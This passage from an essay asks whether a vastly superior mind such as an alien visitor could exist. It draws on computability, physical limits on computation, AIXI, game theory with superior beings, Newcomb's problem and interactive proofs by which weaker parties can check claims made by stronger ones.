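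A mind would then be superior if it could find and use more shortcuts. Wolfram compares a cat, which has about 100 million neurons and no language, with a human, who has about 100 billion, and asks what 100 trillion would make possible. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he wonders whether a bigger brain might use millions. A larger vocabulary alone would be a difference of degree, since we could learn the extra words a few at a time. But he also considers a richer form of language, which might go beyond ours in the way our sentences go beyond the single commands a dog understands. That could be a difference of kind, and he leaves open whether it is possible.

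### Three centuries in an afternoon

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only minds superior to ours in kind. He told Harris that other minds could still differ from ours in speed, memory and the quality of their knowledge. Harris asked him to imagine minds no cleverer than ours that think a million times faster, and so would do about 20,000 years of human thinking in a week.

Harris was worried about machines that humans might build. Deutsch replied that these machines would have thought for one year before they had thought for 20,000, and at that point they would be close enough to us to share their ideas. He added that we could use the same technology to speed up our own brains. These replies offer some reassurance about minds that start out in our society, but not about an alien whose ancestors pulled ahead long before it arrived and whose technology we have never seen.

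His other reply, which he and Pinker gave in their dialogue, is that fast thinking doesn't speed up experiments. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years would take the visitor five years too. But some problems need no experiments, such as working out whether an odd perfect number exists or planning a negotiation. In a three-hour meeting with human diplomats, a being that thinks a million times faster than they do would have the equivalent of more than three centuries to consider its answers.

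On Deutsch's view, nothing the visitor thinks is beyond the diplomats, so they could understand any of those answers given enough time. But the visitor would do a year's thinking every 32 seconds. A student who took a year to master one year of its thought would by then have almost a million more years of it to learn.

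## What logic and physics exclude

An alien that thinks a million times faster than humans would still have to obey logic and the laws of nature. Logicians have proved that certain powers are impossible, and physicists have calculated the maximum speed at which matter can compute. If any argument could rule out a vastly superior being in principle, it would probably start from these results.

### A stone and a program

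According to the paradox of the stone, no being can do everything, because it either can't make a stone too heavy for it to lift or couldn't lift the stone if it made one. The usual reply is that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible, and that a stone too heavy for a being that can lift anything is a contradiction, like a round square. The paradox doesn't arise for a finite being, which can make something it can't lift without contradiction, as a builder does when she pours a concrete block too heavy for her crane.

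Another limit is that no being whose thinking a computer could imitate can always tell whether a program will stop or run for ever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program, and Deutsch believes a computer could imitate the thinking of every physical being. For example, a program that tests the odd numbers in order and stops at the first perfect one will stop only if an odd perfect number exists, so a being that could always tell which programs stop would know whether there is one without searching.

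Suppose someone had written such a program, called Checker. Given any program and any input, Checker prints either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. A programmer then uses it to write another program, called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It runs Checker to find out what that program does when its input is its own text.
3. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

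Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text as input. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if Checker prints "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so a Checker that is always right can't exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. A table could have a row for every program and a column for every program's text, with each cell recording whether that program stops on that text. Contrary does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from the first program on the first text, the second program on the second text, and so on. It therefore matches no row, although the table has a row for every program.

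The proof doesn't identify any particular program the visitor must get wrong. For any finite list of programs, there is a program that gives all the right answers, because it could store them in a table. The hard part is working out those answers, and the visitor could be far better at that than we are.

The visitor's brain might also use unknown physics that no computer can imitate, which might let it always tell whether an ordinary program stops. But if engineers built machines with the same power, a similar argument would show that the visitor couldn't always tell whether those machines stop.

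### Ann does the opposite

A stubborn person can treat a forecaster the way Contrary treats Checker. If the visitor tells Ann that she will turn her head to the left, and she cares only about proving it wrong, she will turn to the right. Even an omniscient visitor couldn't announce her choice correctly, because it can say only "left" or "right" and she will do the opposite.

The philosopher Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) uses an experiment to answer the objection that an omniscient being would know which announcement Ann was unable to defy. A predictor who guesses at random has an even chance of announcing what an omniscient one would have announced. If Ann defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched an omniscient predictor's announcement is 1 in 1,024.

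Scriven also claimed that in some cases nobody can make a correct prediction even in secret, except by a lucky guess. He set three conditions:

1. The chooser acts rationally and is able to take any of at least two options.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options.
3. She knows all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

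If the information implied that Ann would turn left, she would work this out and turn right. So the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Scriven concluded that God could know what people will do only by keeping his knowledge from them or by taking away their capacity to be contrary. He added that, under certain conditions, omniscience is compatible with only one god.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. Scriven wants to show that Ann is unpredictable in principle, not just too hard for a badly equipped predictor. He must therefore assume that the predictor can do enough calculation to finish its prediction and that Ann can do enough to repeat it. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so each one's task grows with the other's powers.

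For any predictor there may be a chooser who can calculate enough to avoid being predicted, and for any chooser there may be a predictor that can calculate enough to predict her choice. It doesn't follow that both can calculate enough at once. Similarly, a child can always name a larger number than another child has named, but they can't both have named the larger one. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both calculations could ever finish, and took Scriven's conclusion as a good reason to think they couldn't. They also considered a chooser who may calculate for as long as she likes. If the predictor could do the same, neither would ever stop.

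Their reply matters for the visitor because a vastly superior being would presumably do far more calculation than Ann. It could study her brain, write "right" on a card and seal the card in an envelope, and she could not work out what it had written. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing after a reliable predictor has acted, also involves a sealed prediction. Ann could still toss a quantum coin, whose result is not determined by any earlier fact, and let it decide which way she turns her head. The visitor would then be correct only half the time. So the contrary chooser rules out a being that can truthfully announce every human action, but not one that can secretly predict nearly all of them.

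### Two devices that try to infer each other

Wolpert, who argued that people may be unable to conceive of much of reality, also proved a theorem about knowledge in general in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). The paper treats predicting, observing and remembering as the same kind of activity. It starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device that does any of these activities has a *setup*, which includes its program and the question it must answer, and a *conclusion*, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history of the universe because the device is part of the universe.

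One device *weakly infers* another if it has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the other's conclusion yes?" and a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is the other's conclusion no?" A guarantee means that the answer is correct in every possible history that contains the setup. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

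To prove this, suppose that Ann and the visitor could weakly infer each other. Someone sets up the visitor to answer "Is Ann's conclusion yes?" and sets up Ann to answer "Is the visitor's conclusion no?" Since the two are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. If Ann's conclusion in that history is yes, the visitor's must also be yes, but then the correct answer to Ann's question is no. If her conclusion is no, the visitor's must be no, and the correct answer to her question is yes. Ann is wrong in both cases, so she and the visitor cannot both weakly infer each other.

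The theorem assumes that the devices are distinguishable, meaning that setting up one doesn't restrict how people can set up the other. Without this condition, the two may be able to infer each other. Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can force another into any setup and correctly answer both questions about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they aren't distinguishable.

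These results don't depend on what the laws of physics are, and would apply even to devices more powerful than any computer. Wolpert also shows that every device has at least one yes-or-no question, such as "Will your conclusion be no?", that no setup guarantees it will answer correctly. This is true even if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand. Laplace claimed that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error in a universe that ran like clockwork. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in this limited sense.

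Two independent beings therefore cannot both always infer each other's conclusions, but one being could still infer everyone else's. The visitor might reliably predict what every human will conclude, as long as no human could reliably predict the visitor's conclusions. Wolpert also proves that for any single fact about the universe that could have been otherwise, some possible device can infer it. The questions a device is guaranteed to fail are mostly about the device itself, and being unable to answer them would hardly make the visitor a worse doctor or engineer.

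### Four hundred switches

Suppose a panel has 400 switches and a lamp that lights for only one combination. There are 2^400 combinations, or about 2.6 × 10^120. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), the physicist Seth Lloyd found in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. Even an alien intelligence as large as the universe would therefore not have had time to try every combination.

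Faster computers barely help, because each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more switches in the same time. A quantum computer needs only about the square root of the number of trials, but that only doubles the number of switches it can handle.

Most problems that people care about, such as drawing up a timetable, have structure that a clever solver might use to find a shortcut. Nobody has proved whether a fast method always exists for these problems. For chess, mathematicians have proved that the time needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever method is used. No being could therefore play perfectly on boards of every size in a reasonable time, though an alien could play better than humans without playing perfectly.

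Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice. They also mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles require exponential time in the worst case. These refutations may contain mistakes. But a conjectured limit is less secure than the halting theorem, which has been proved, because it might not exist, and a superior being would be more likely than we are to discover this.

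### The weather in a year's time

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles in a fixed time, then:

length of forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error in the first measurement)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that our first measurements are 32 times as accurate as the forecast needs to be. Since 32 is 2^5, the errors can double five times before the forecast becomes too inaccurate, so we can forecast ten days ahead. An alien visitor with instruments a million times as accurate as ours could tolerate about 20 more doublings and forecast 50 days ahead. Over a year, errors would double more than 180 times, so the first measurements would have to be about 10^55 times as accurate as the forecast. To predict temperatures to within a degree, the visitor would have to start with temperatures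 correct to about 55 decimal places. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors at small scales seem to grow faster than this.

Chaos therefore prevents a being that measures with finite precision from knowing the weather on every future day. It limits control less than prediction. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick standing on its end will fall, but many people can balance one on a hand by correcting each small movement as it starts. An alien with good enough sensors and machines might similarly control systems that it couldn't predict far ahead.

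### How much a kilogram could compute

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. But the laws of mechanics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so some trace of the difference has to survive. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that if it ends up in the invisible motion of molecules, it adds at least *k* ln 2 to their entropy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying by the temperature *T* gives the heat released. The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered this minimum, which at 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, is:

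*k* × *T* × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit

A device that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second at that temperature. A colder device could erase more. A computer can also save most of this energy by not erasing bits. Turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, for example, loses no information because it can be reversed. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do every computation in reversible steps. In practice it still has to erase some bits, if only to correct its errors.

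Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ* ÷ 2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², its energy is about 9 × 10^16 joules, so:

maximum rate = 2*E* ÷ π*ħ* ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second

This computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel operations and a billion for sequential ones. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit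 on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

A larger computer can do more in total, but its parts take longer to communicate because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter and about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A mind as wide as that orbit would be more like a company whose departments write to one another than a single person. But the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, so a mind that used light could be 450 kilometres across and have delays no longer than those in a human brain.

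Estimating how much computing the brain does is much harder. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One method divides the brain's energy use by Landauer's minimum. Another estimates how much computing would reproduce the signals between neurons. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 a second, but warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

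| System | Rate per second | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith's estimate) | 10^15 probably enough | arithmetic operations |
| 20-watt device at 300 kelvin | at most 7 × 10^21 | erased bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | about 10^40 | simple operations on bits |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy (Lloyd) | at most 5.4 × 10^50 | simple operations on bits |

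The ratio of one row to another isn't a ratio of intelligence. One arithmetic operation consists of many simple operations on bits, and a brain may not work by arithmetic at all. If we generously assume that each arithmetic operation takes a million operations on bits, Carlsmith's estimate becomes 10^21 operations on bits a second. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is still 10^19 times higher.

A vastly superior being has to outperform all of humanity combined. At Carlsmith's figure for one brain, eight billion brains would need 8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's minimum would be about 23 million watts, which a small power station could supply. Nobody knows how to build a computer that efficient, but the laws of physics don't forbid it.

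The physical limit on computation is therefore far beyond the human brain's capacity, which leaves plenty of room for a being that thinks much faster than we do or remembers much more. But energy isn't enough, since a kilogram of sugar contains as much as Lloyd's computer and doesn't think. A being also needs the right program, and we can't tell from these figures whether some program would let it understand things that we never could.

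### The best possible learner

AIXI, the hypothetical agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, comes from mathematics, not physics. According to Genewein and colleagues, it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the result well. Because it aims to maximize long-term reward, it explores only when it expects to learn something useful.

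No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it would have to consider run forever without producing a prediction, and, as Turing showed, no program can identify all of them. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that simple versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

If a computer could imitate the visitor, the visitor would score below AIXI, as we do. Any number of minds could still rank between us and the visitor, and more between the visitor and AIXI. AIXI also sets a limit on how much anyone can learn from a given amount of evidence. If we weight possible worlds as AIXI does, no agent can make fewer prediction mistakes on average than AIXI. A visitor that sees an unfamiliar coin land heads once can't know whether the coin is biased, however intelligent it is.

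AIXI isn't all-knowing even in theory. It considers only computable hypotheses, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that can reason about worlds that include themselves and others like them.

### Whether more computation would achieve much

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on artificial superintelligence, all of which would also apply to an alien. Physics limits speed, energy and memory, and logic and complexity put some problems out of reach. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so nobody can predict or control everything. Experiments take time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible in a finite space. These limits rule out an omniscient or omnipotent being, but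 Genewein and colleagues stress that it is hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of the past.

A superior being might do far more computation than we can without achieving much more. In the weather example, a million times the precision extended the visitor's forecast by only 40 days. If every new ability took ten times as much computation as the last, a being with 10^15 times our computing power would be only fifteen abilities ahead. Genewein and colleagues expect progress to depend on whether computing power grows faster than the effort each new discovery requires, and say that nobody can reliably predict whether it will.

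But a superior being might also have better methods, which could let it get much more than we do from the same amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues note that simply searching through more possibilities fails in almost every realistic task, including chess, and that most of the gains have come from better ways of searching. Small advantages also compound. If the being's technology improved by one per cent a year more than ours, it would be about 145 times as good as ours after 500 years.

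Diminishing returns would rule out vastly superior beings only if nearly every task were like noughts and crosses, with hardly any room to do better than we do. There was plenty of room for improvement in 1800, when people had much the same brains as we have but couldn't prevent polio, fly across an ocean or send a message around the world in a second. For the objection to succeed, that room would have to have run out on nearly every task in the roughly two centuries since, and nobody has given a reason to think that it has. We still can't cure dementia, for example, and no known law of physics prevents a cure. A visitor might therefore forecast the weather only a few weeks further ahead than we can, but have medicine centuries ahead of ours.

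## Whether humans could recognise and trust a superior being

An alien might say that its medicine is centuries ahead of ours. If nobody on Earth can follow its reasoning, people will have to judge the claim by whether the treatments work, as they already judge chess players by their results.

*Belief in Intelligence* asks what a weak player can mean by calling Garry Kasparov better than an ordinary grandmaster. She can't predict either man's moves, and she would make the same guess for both, namely whatever move looks best to her. But she expects the game to end in a win for Kasparov, and she could be wrong. Similarly, a passenger whose friend drives her to the airport through a strange city can't predict any of the turns but is sure she will arrive, because she knows that her friend wants to get her there, plans well and knows the streets.

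Humans can't judge how skilfully a being acts unless they know its goal. The rules of chess define winning, but humans may not know what an alien visitor wants, so they may be unable to tell whether a puzzling act is brilliant or a blunder. A test of its ability therefore needs a goal that humans set and can judge. It should also cover many different tasks, because reliably achieving one goal doesn't require great intelligence. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C, even though nobody can predict exactly when it will turn on the heating.

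Results can be strong evidence. Suppose a stranger claims to be 800 Elo points stronger than the world champion, and a sceptic thinks the two are equal. If we ignore draws, the stranger has a 99 per cent chance of winning each game if the claim is true, and a 50 per cent chance if the sceptic is right. For ten wins in a row, the ratio of the two chances is:

0.99^10 ÷ 0.5^10 ≈ 0.904 × 1,024 ≈ 926

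Ten wins therefore multiply the odds that the stranger's claim is true by more than 900. But the stranger might be a mediocre player using a chess program hidden in his shoe, which would beat the champion just as easily.

Humans should test a visitor with a task that no human can do with any existing tool. For example, a computer can multiply two well-chosen 500-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from their product. Humans could give the visitor the product and ask for the primes, and anyone with a computer could check the answer. A correct answer wouldn't prove great intelligence, because the visitor may have inherited a quantum computer large enough to find the primes.

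### Magic, gods and conjurors

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, this statement, known as Clarke's third law, first appeared in a 1968 letter to *Science* about UFOs. Barry Gehm later restated it as "Any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced."

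Whether something looks like magic depends on the observer as well as the technology. A mobile phone would look like magic to someone from 1800, but not to the engineer who designed it. Audiences can't explain a good conjuror's tricks, so a visitor that does something humans can't explain may have advanced technology or may just be good at deceiving people.

The American science writer Michael Shermer extended Clarke's law to minds in *Shermer's Last Law* (2002): "Any sufficiently advanced ETI [extraterrestrial intelligence] is indistinguishable from God." Western religions describe God as omniscient and omnipotent. Humans fall so far short of this that, in his view, we couldn't tell a being with unlimited powers from one that had far more than we do.

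Shermer also expected any aliens we meet to be far ahead of us. The Voyager 1 spacecraft would need more than 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star system, so a civilisation only slightly more advanced than ours is unlikely to reach us. He thought a lead of about a million years was realistic. If other civilisations' leads were spread evenly between zero and a million years, only one in 10,000 would be less than a century ahead of us. But an older civilisation may not be much more capable, because its technology may have stopped improving long ago.

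Shermer is right that no test could show a visitor to be omnipotent, since it might fail the next one, but a failure would be good evidence that it isn't. Wells's Martians looked invincible until they died of an infection. A god could fail on purpose, but a being's mistakes would be a strange reason to think it divine. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, in NHPR's *Of Alien Intelligence, The Supernatural And Divinity*, says that some people in the Americas took the first Europeans for gods because of their ships and firearms. Historians dispute how often this happened. Anyone who made this mistake could have corrected it by seeing that the Europeans went hungry, quarrelled and died.

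In a later column, Shermer argued that any being our instruments could detect would have to be a natural one. This answers the question by definition, whatever the being does. He also quotes a critic whose reply to his law is more useful. The critic would accept a god on miraculous evidence, but only provisionally, in case aliens turned out to be responsible. People could accept a visitor's superiority provisionally too, and change their minds if they found evidence of cheating, such as a chess program in the visitor's shoe.

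### What the visitor might make of us

The visitor might also fail to recognise our intelligence. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, accept that beings who can travel between the stars must be more intelligent than humans, but argue that they need not understand us or even notice that we are intelligent. Most people don't think of fish as intelligent in the way humans are, and a visitor might see us as we see fish. It could then regard our cities, radio signals and equations as we regard coral reefs, as things that a kind of animal naturally produces.

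One of Szocik and Abylkasymova's reasons comes from evolution. Humans are born without claws, armour or other natural defences, and make up for it with intelligence. A species with better bodies might not need intelligence for the problems we solve by thinking, and might use it for something else. They also borrow from feminist philosophy the idea that what people know depends on their place in society. An alien would differ from us in both biology and society, so they see no reason to assume that its knowledge would be a more advanced version of ours.

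A visitor that didn't recognise our intelligence wouldn't attack us out of fear that we were planning to attack it. It might protect life on Earth, as space agencies try not to contaminate other planets. It might also kill people when it lands and take no notice, as drivers do when they hit insects. In the worst case, it might destroy all the life it finds to stop any of it from evolving into a threat.

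These are coherent possibilities, but the title's "unable" is too strong. Biologists have discovered that octopuses solve problems, despite sharing neither a body plan nor a society with them. A visitor that outperforms humanity at nearly every task should be better than our biologists at finding out what other animals can do, unless this is one of its rare weaknesses. It seems more likely to measure our abilities accurately and be unimpressed. Biologists admire how ants find their way home, but they don't consult them. If a visitor ignored us, we couldn't infer that it was stupid or that it hadn't noticed us.

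### A being that would rather hide

The political scientist Steven Brams studied encounters with superior beings using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), Brams asks how such a being would act differently from us and whether we could know. He mostly has God in mind, but in *Belief in God* (1982) he allows that the player could be some more secular superior being.

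In his revelation game, the being either reveals itself or hides, and a person either believes in it or doesn't. Brams assumes that the being mainly wants her to believe and, other things being equal, prefers to hide. The person mainly wants the evidence to bear out her belief or disbelief and, other things being equal, prefers to believe. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the being's rank comes first:

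| | Person believes | Person doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reveals itself | (3, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Being hides | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The being does better by hiding whatever the person does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if she believes and 2 rather than 1 if she doesn't. A person who knows the being's preferences can therefore expect it to hide, in which case she gets 3 by disbelieving and only 2 by believing. The result is (2, 3), with the being's payoff listed first, and neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer (3, 4), where the being reveals itself and the person believes, but that outcome is unstable because the being would then do better by hiding.

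Predicting the person's choice wouldn't help the being, since it would hide whether she believed or not. The being would benefit from visibly choosing first. It would know that she would believe if it revealed itself and disbelieve if it hid, so it would reveal itself for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. Brams rejected this solution for agnostics, because someone who doesn't know whether a being exists can't tell whether it has chosen. That objection doesn't apply once a ship has landed in front of everyone.

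Brams later reached a similar result by keeping the same preferences but letting the players take turns. In *The revelation game*, they start at (2, 3). The being reveals itself, which moves them to (1, 1), and the person responds by believing, which takes them to (3, 4). The being could now hide to get 4, but it foresees that she would then stop believing and return them to (2, 3), so it stays at (3, 4).

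If Brams's original version is right, we should expect silence whether or not a superior being exists. By the formula for updating odds, silence would then not change the odds that one exists. But this conclusion depends entirely on the preferences Brams gave the being. He took them largely from the Hebrew Bible, in which God wants people to show faith, and admitted that a being's real preferences are hard to know. Vierling-Claassen (2008), in a review of *Superior Beings*, suggested working out what preferences different religions would assign to each player.

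A small change in the being's preferences removes the paradox. Brams noted that if the being would rather reveal itself to a person who believes, (3, 4) becomes (4, 4) and (4, 2) becomes (3, 2), so both players can get their best outcome. A visitor that wanted company or trade would probably have preferences like these. One that wanted to study humans without disturbing them might prefer that nobody believed in it, and the outcome that disappoints Brams's being would then be the one it wanted. The game also treats belief as a choice, but few people could choose not to believe in a ship they saw above their city.

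### Playing Chicken with a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose that Ann plays against the visitor, with the visitor's rank first:

| | Ann swerves | Ann drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor swerves | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Visitor drives on | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

The visitor can predict Ann's choice perfectly, and she knows it. If she swerves, the visitor will drive on and she will get 2. If she drives on, the visitor will foresee this and swerve, because 2 is better for it than a crash, and she will get 4. So Ann drives on and the visitor gives way, which Brams calls the paradox of omniscience. Ann wins here because the visitor's forecast is right, unlike in the earlier example, where she stubbornly turned her head the other way to prove a forecast wrong.

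Brams writes in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that Chicken is one of six games of this kind, out of 78 in which each player has two choices. He thinks the being can escape the paradox if both players can keep changing course after their first choice, because it can then respond to what Ann does. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that there is no escape in normal games, where each player chooses once. The two positions are compatible if they apply to games with different rules.

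Ann's tactic is only as safe as the visitor's predictions are accurate. Suppose that she values the three outcomes without a crash at 4, 3 and 2, and a crash at −100. If the visitor predicts her correctly with probability *p*, her expected values are:

driving on: 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

swerving: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

Driving on is better only if *p* is above 103 ÷ 105, or about 98.1 per cent, so in Chicken Ann can exploit the visitor's superiority only if she is almost certain of it. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, calculate thresholds this way for other games, including one that models the Cuban missile crisis.

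A comment on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests that a God would refuse to play Chicken or would change the game. An alien visitor could do the same. Foreknowledge is a weakness in Chicken only for a player that the other player can hurt. If the visitor's vehicle would survive a crash undamaged, a crash would no longer be its worst outcome, and it could keep driving straight whatever it predicted the other driver would do.

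Brams calls a superior being *undecidable* if a person playing a game with it can't tell that it is superior, because an ordinary player would have done just as well. At the end of *Superior Beings*, he counts 57 games in which each player has two choices and no outcome is best for both. In 31 of them, the being's special powers make no difference. In *Divine Games*, Brams (2024) concludes that people should keep an open mind about whether a superior being exists.

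The count is less troubling than it looks, because it can't be read as a probability unless real encounters are spread evenly over the 57 games, which nobody has shown. A game with two choices for each player also leaves little room to outplay anyone, as noughts and crosses does. An examiner who used only such games might find a visitor's superiority undecidable even if the visitor could beat the examiner at chess.

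### A thousand dollars and a million

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about a very good predictor, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Gizmodo retells it with an omniscient alien called Zentarr. In the usual version, Ann faces a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The day before, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box. If it expected her to take both, it left the closed box empty. It can't change the contents now.

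Suppose that the visitor is right with probability *p* whichever choice Ann makes. Her conditional expectations, meaning the average amounts that people who make each choice receive, are:

closed box only: 1,000,000 × *p*

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)

Taking one box and taking both have the same conditional expectation when the visitor's accuracy, *p*, equals 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.5005. Above 50.05 per cent, taking one box has the higher expectation. At 99 per cent, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000.

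Causal decision theorists, who judge a choice by what it brings about, reply that Ann should take both boxes. The money is either in the closed box or not, and nothing she does now can change that. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. A friend who could see into the closed box would always tell her to take both. Causal theorists think that anyone who decides by the conditional expectations is mistaking a sign of a good outcome for a cause of one. If a gene caused both heart disease and a taste for coffee, disliking coffee would be a good sign, but giving it up wouldn't protect anyone's heart.

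Defenders of taking one box point out that they tend to leave with a million dollars, while causal theorists tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the visitor has decided to reward people who choose badly. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

Newcomb's problem only needs a predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is much less impressive than people often assume. A friend who knows Ann's opinions about philosophy could easily do that well. It would take millions of trials to tell a predictor with exactly that accuracy from a coin. A predictor's overall record can also mislead. If seven people in ten take both boxes, a predictor that always expects this will be right 70 per cent of the time, but everyone who takes one box will leave with nothing. Ann therefore needs to know how often the visitor was right about people who took one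 box and, separately, about people who took both.

Both sides also assume that the visitor followed its stated rules when it filled the boxes. A visitor could predict people perfectly and still lie about the money, so we need some way to check what it says.

### How the weak can check the strong

Someone with no sense of taste can still test a friend who claims that two wines taste different. She secretly pours one of them, asks the friend which it is, and repeats this many times. If the friend is always right, she can conclude that the wines differ. Interactive proofs use the same idea.

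In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, like a chart of who knows whom. Two graphs are the same if someone can turn one into the other by renaming its dots. If the visitor claims that two graphs are the same, it can hand Ann the list of new names, and she can check every line. If it claims that they differ, it has to convince her that no list would work, and there are about 2.7 × 10^32 possible lists for graphs with only 30 dots. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this in the 1980s:

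1. Ann secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the visitor the result.
3. The visitor says which graph she started with.

If the graphs differ, the renamed graph matches only one of them, so a sufficiently capable visitor always answers correctly. If they are the same, Ann could equally well have made it from either. However intelligent the visitor is, it can then only guess, and it has a chance of one half of being right. The chance that a cheat survives 20 rounds is:

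(1/2)^20 = 1 ÷ 1,048,576

This is less than one in a million. Ann doesn't have to trust the visitor or know how it finds its answers, but she does have to keep her choice of graph secret. A visitor that could predict her would know which graph she'd pick on a whim, and one that could see through walls could watch her toss a coin. She would need a quantum coin and a room the visitor can't see into, and she might be unable to tell whether any room is private enough.

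### Catching a lie about a lamp

In other interactive proofs, a liar has to tell one lie after another until the checker can expose the last one. Suppose a lamp lights only when two switches are both on. Let *x* stand for the first switch and *y* for the second, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then *x* × *y* is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't. Only one of the four settings lights the lamp, so the four values of *x* × *y* add up to 1. Now suppose the visitor falsely claims that they add up to 2.

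1. Ann asks for a formula that gives the total for each position of the first switch. The true formula is *x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support its claim of 2, the visitor has to lie, so it sends 2*x*.
2. Ann picks a random number, say 7, to replace *x*. By the visitor's formula, the values of 7 × *y* at 0 and 1 should add up to 14. She asks for a formula in *y*. The true one is 7*y*, so the visitor lies again and sends 14*y*.
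3. Ann picks another random number, say 5, to replace *y*. The visitor's formula gives 14 × 5 = 70. She multiplies 7 by 5 herself and gets 35, so she knows that it has lied.

Ann accepts only formulas that describe straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. So a false formula helps the visitor only if she happens to pick the one number where it agrees with the true formula. If she picks from a million numbers, a lying visitor would go undetected at most about twice in a million attempts. For a panel with 400 switches, she would need 400 rounds and longer formulas, but she wouldn't have to try all 2^400 combinations. The visitor would have to do the enormous calculation behind its answers.

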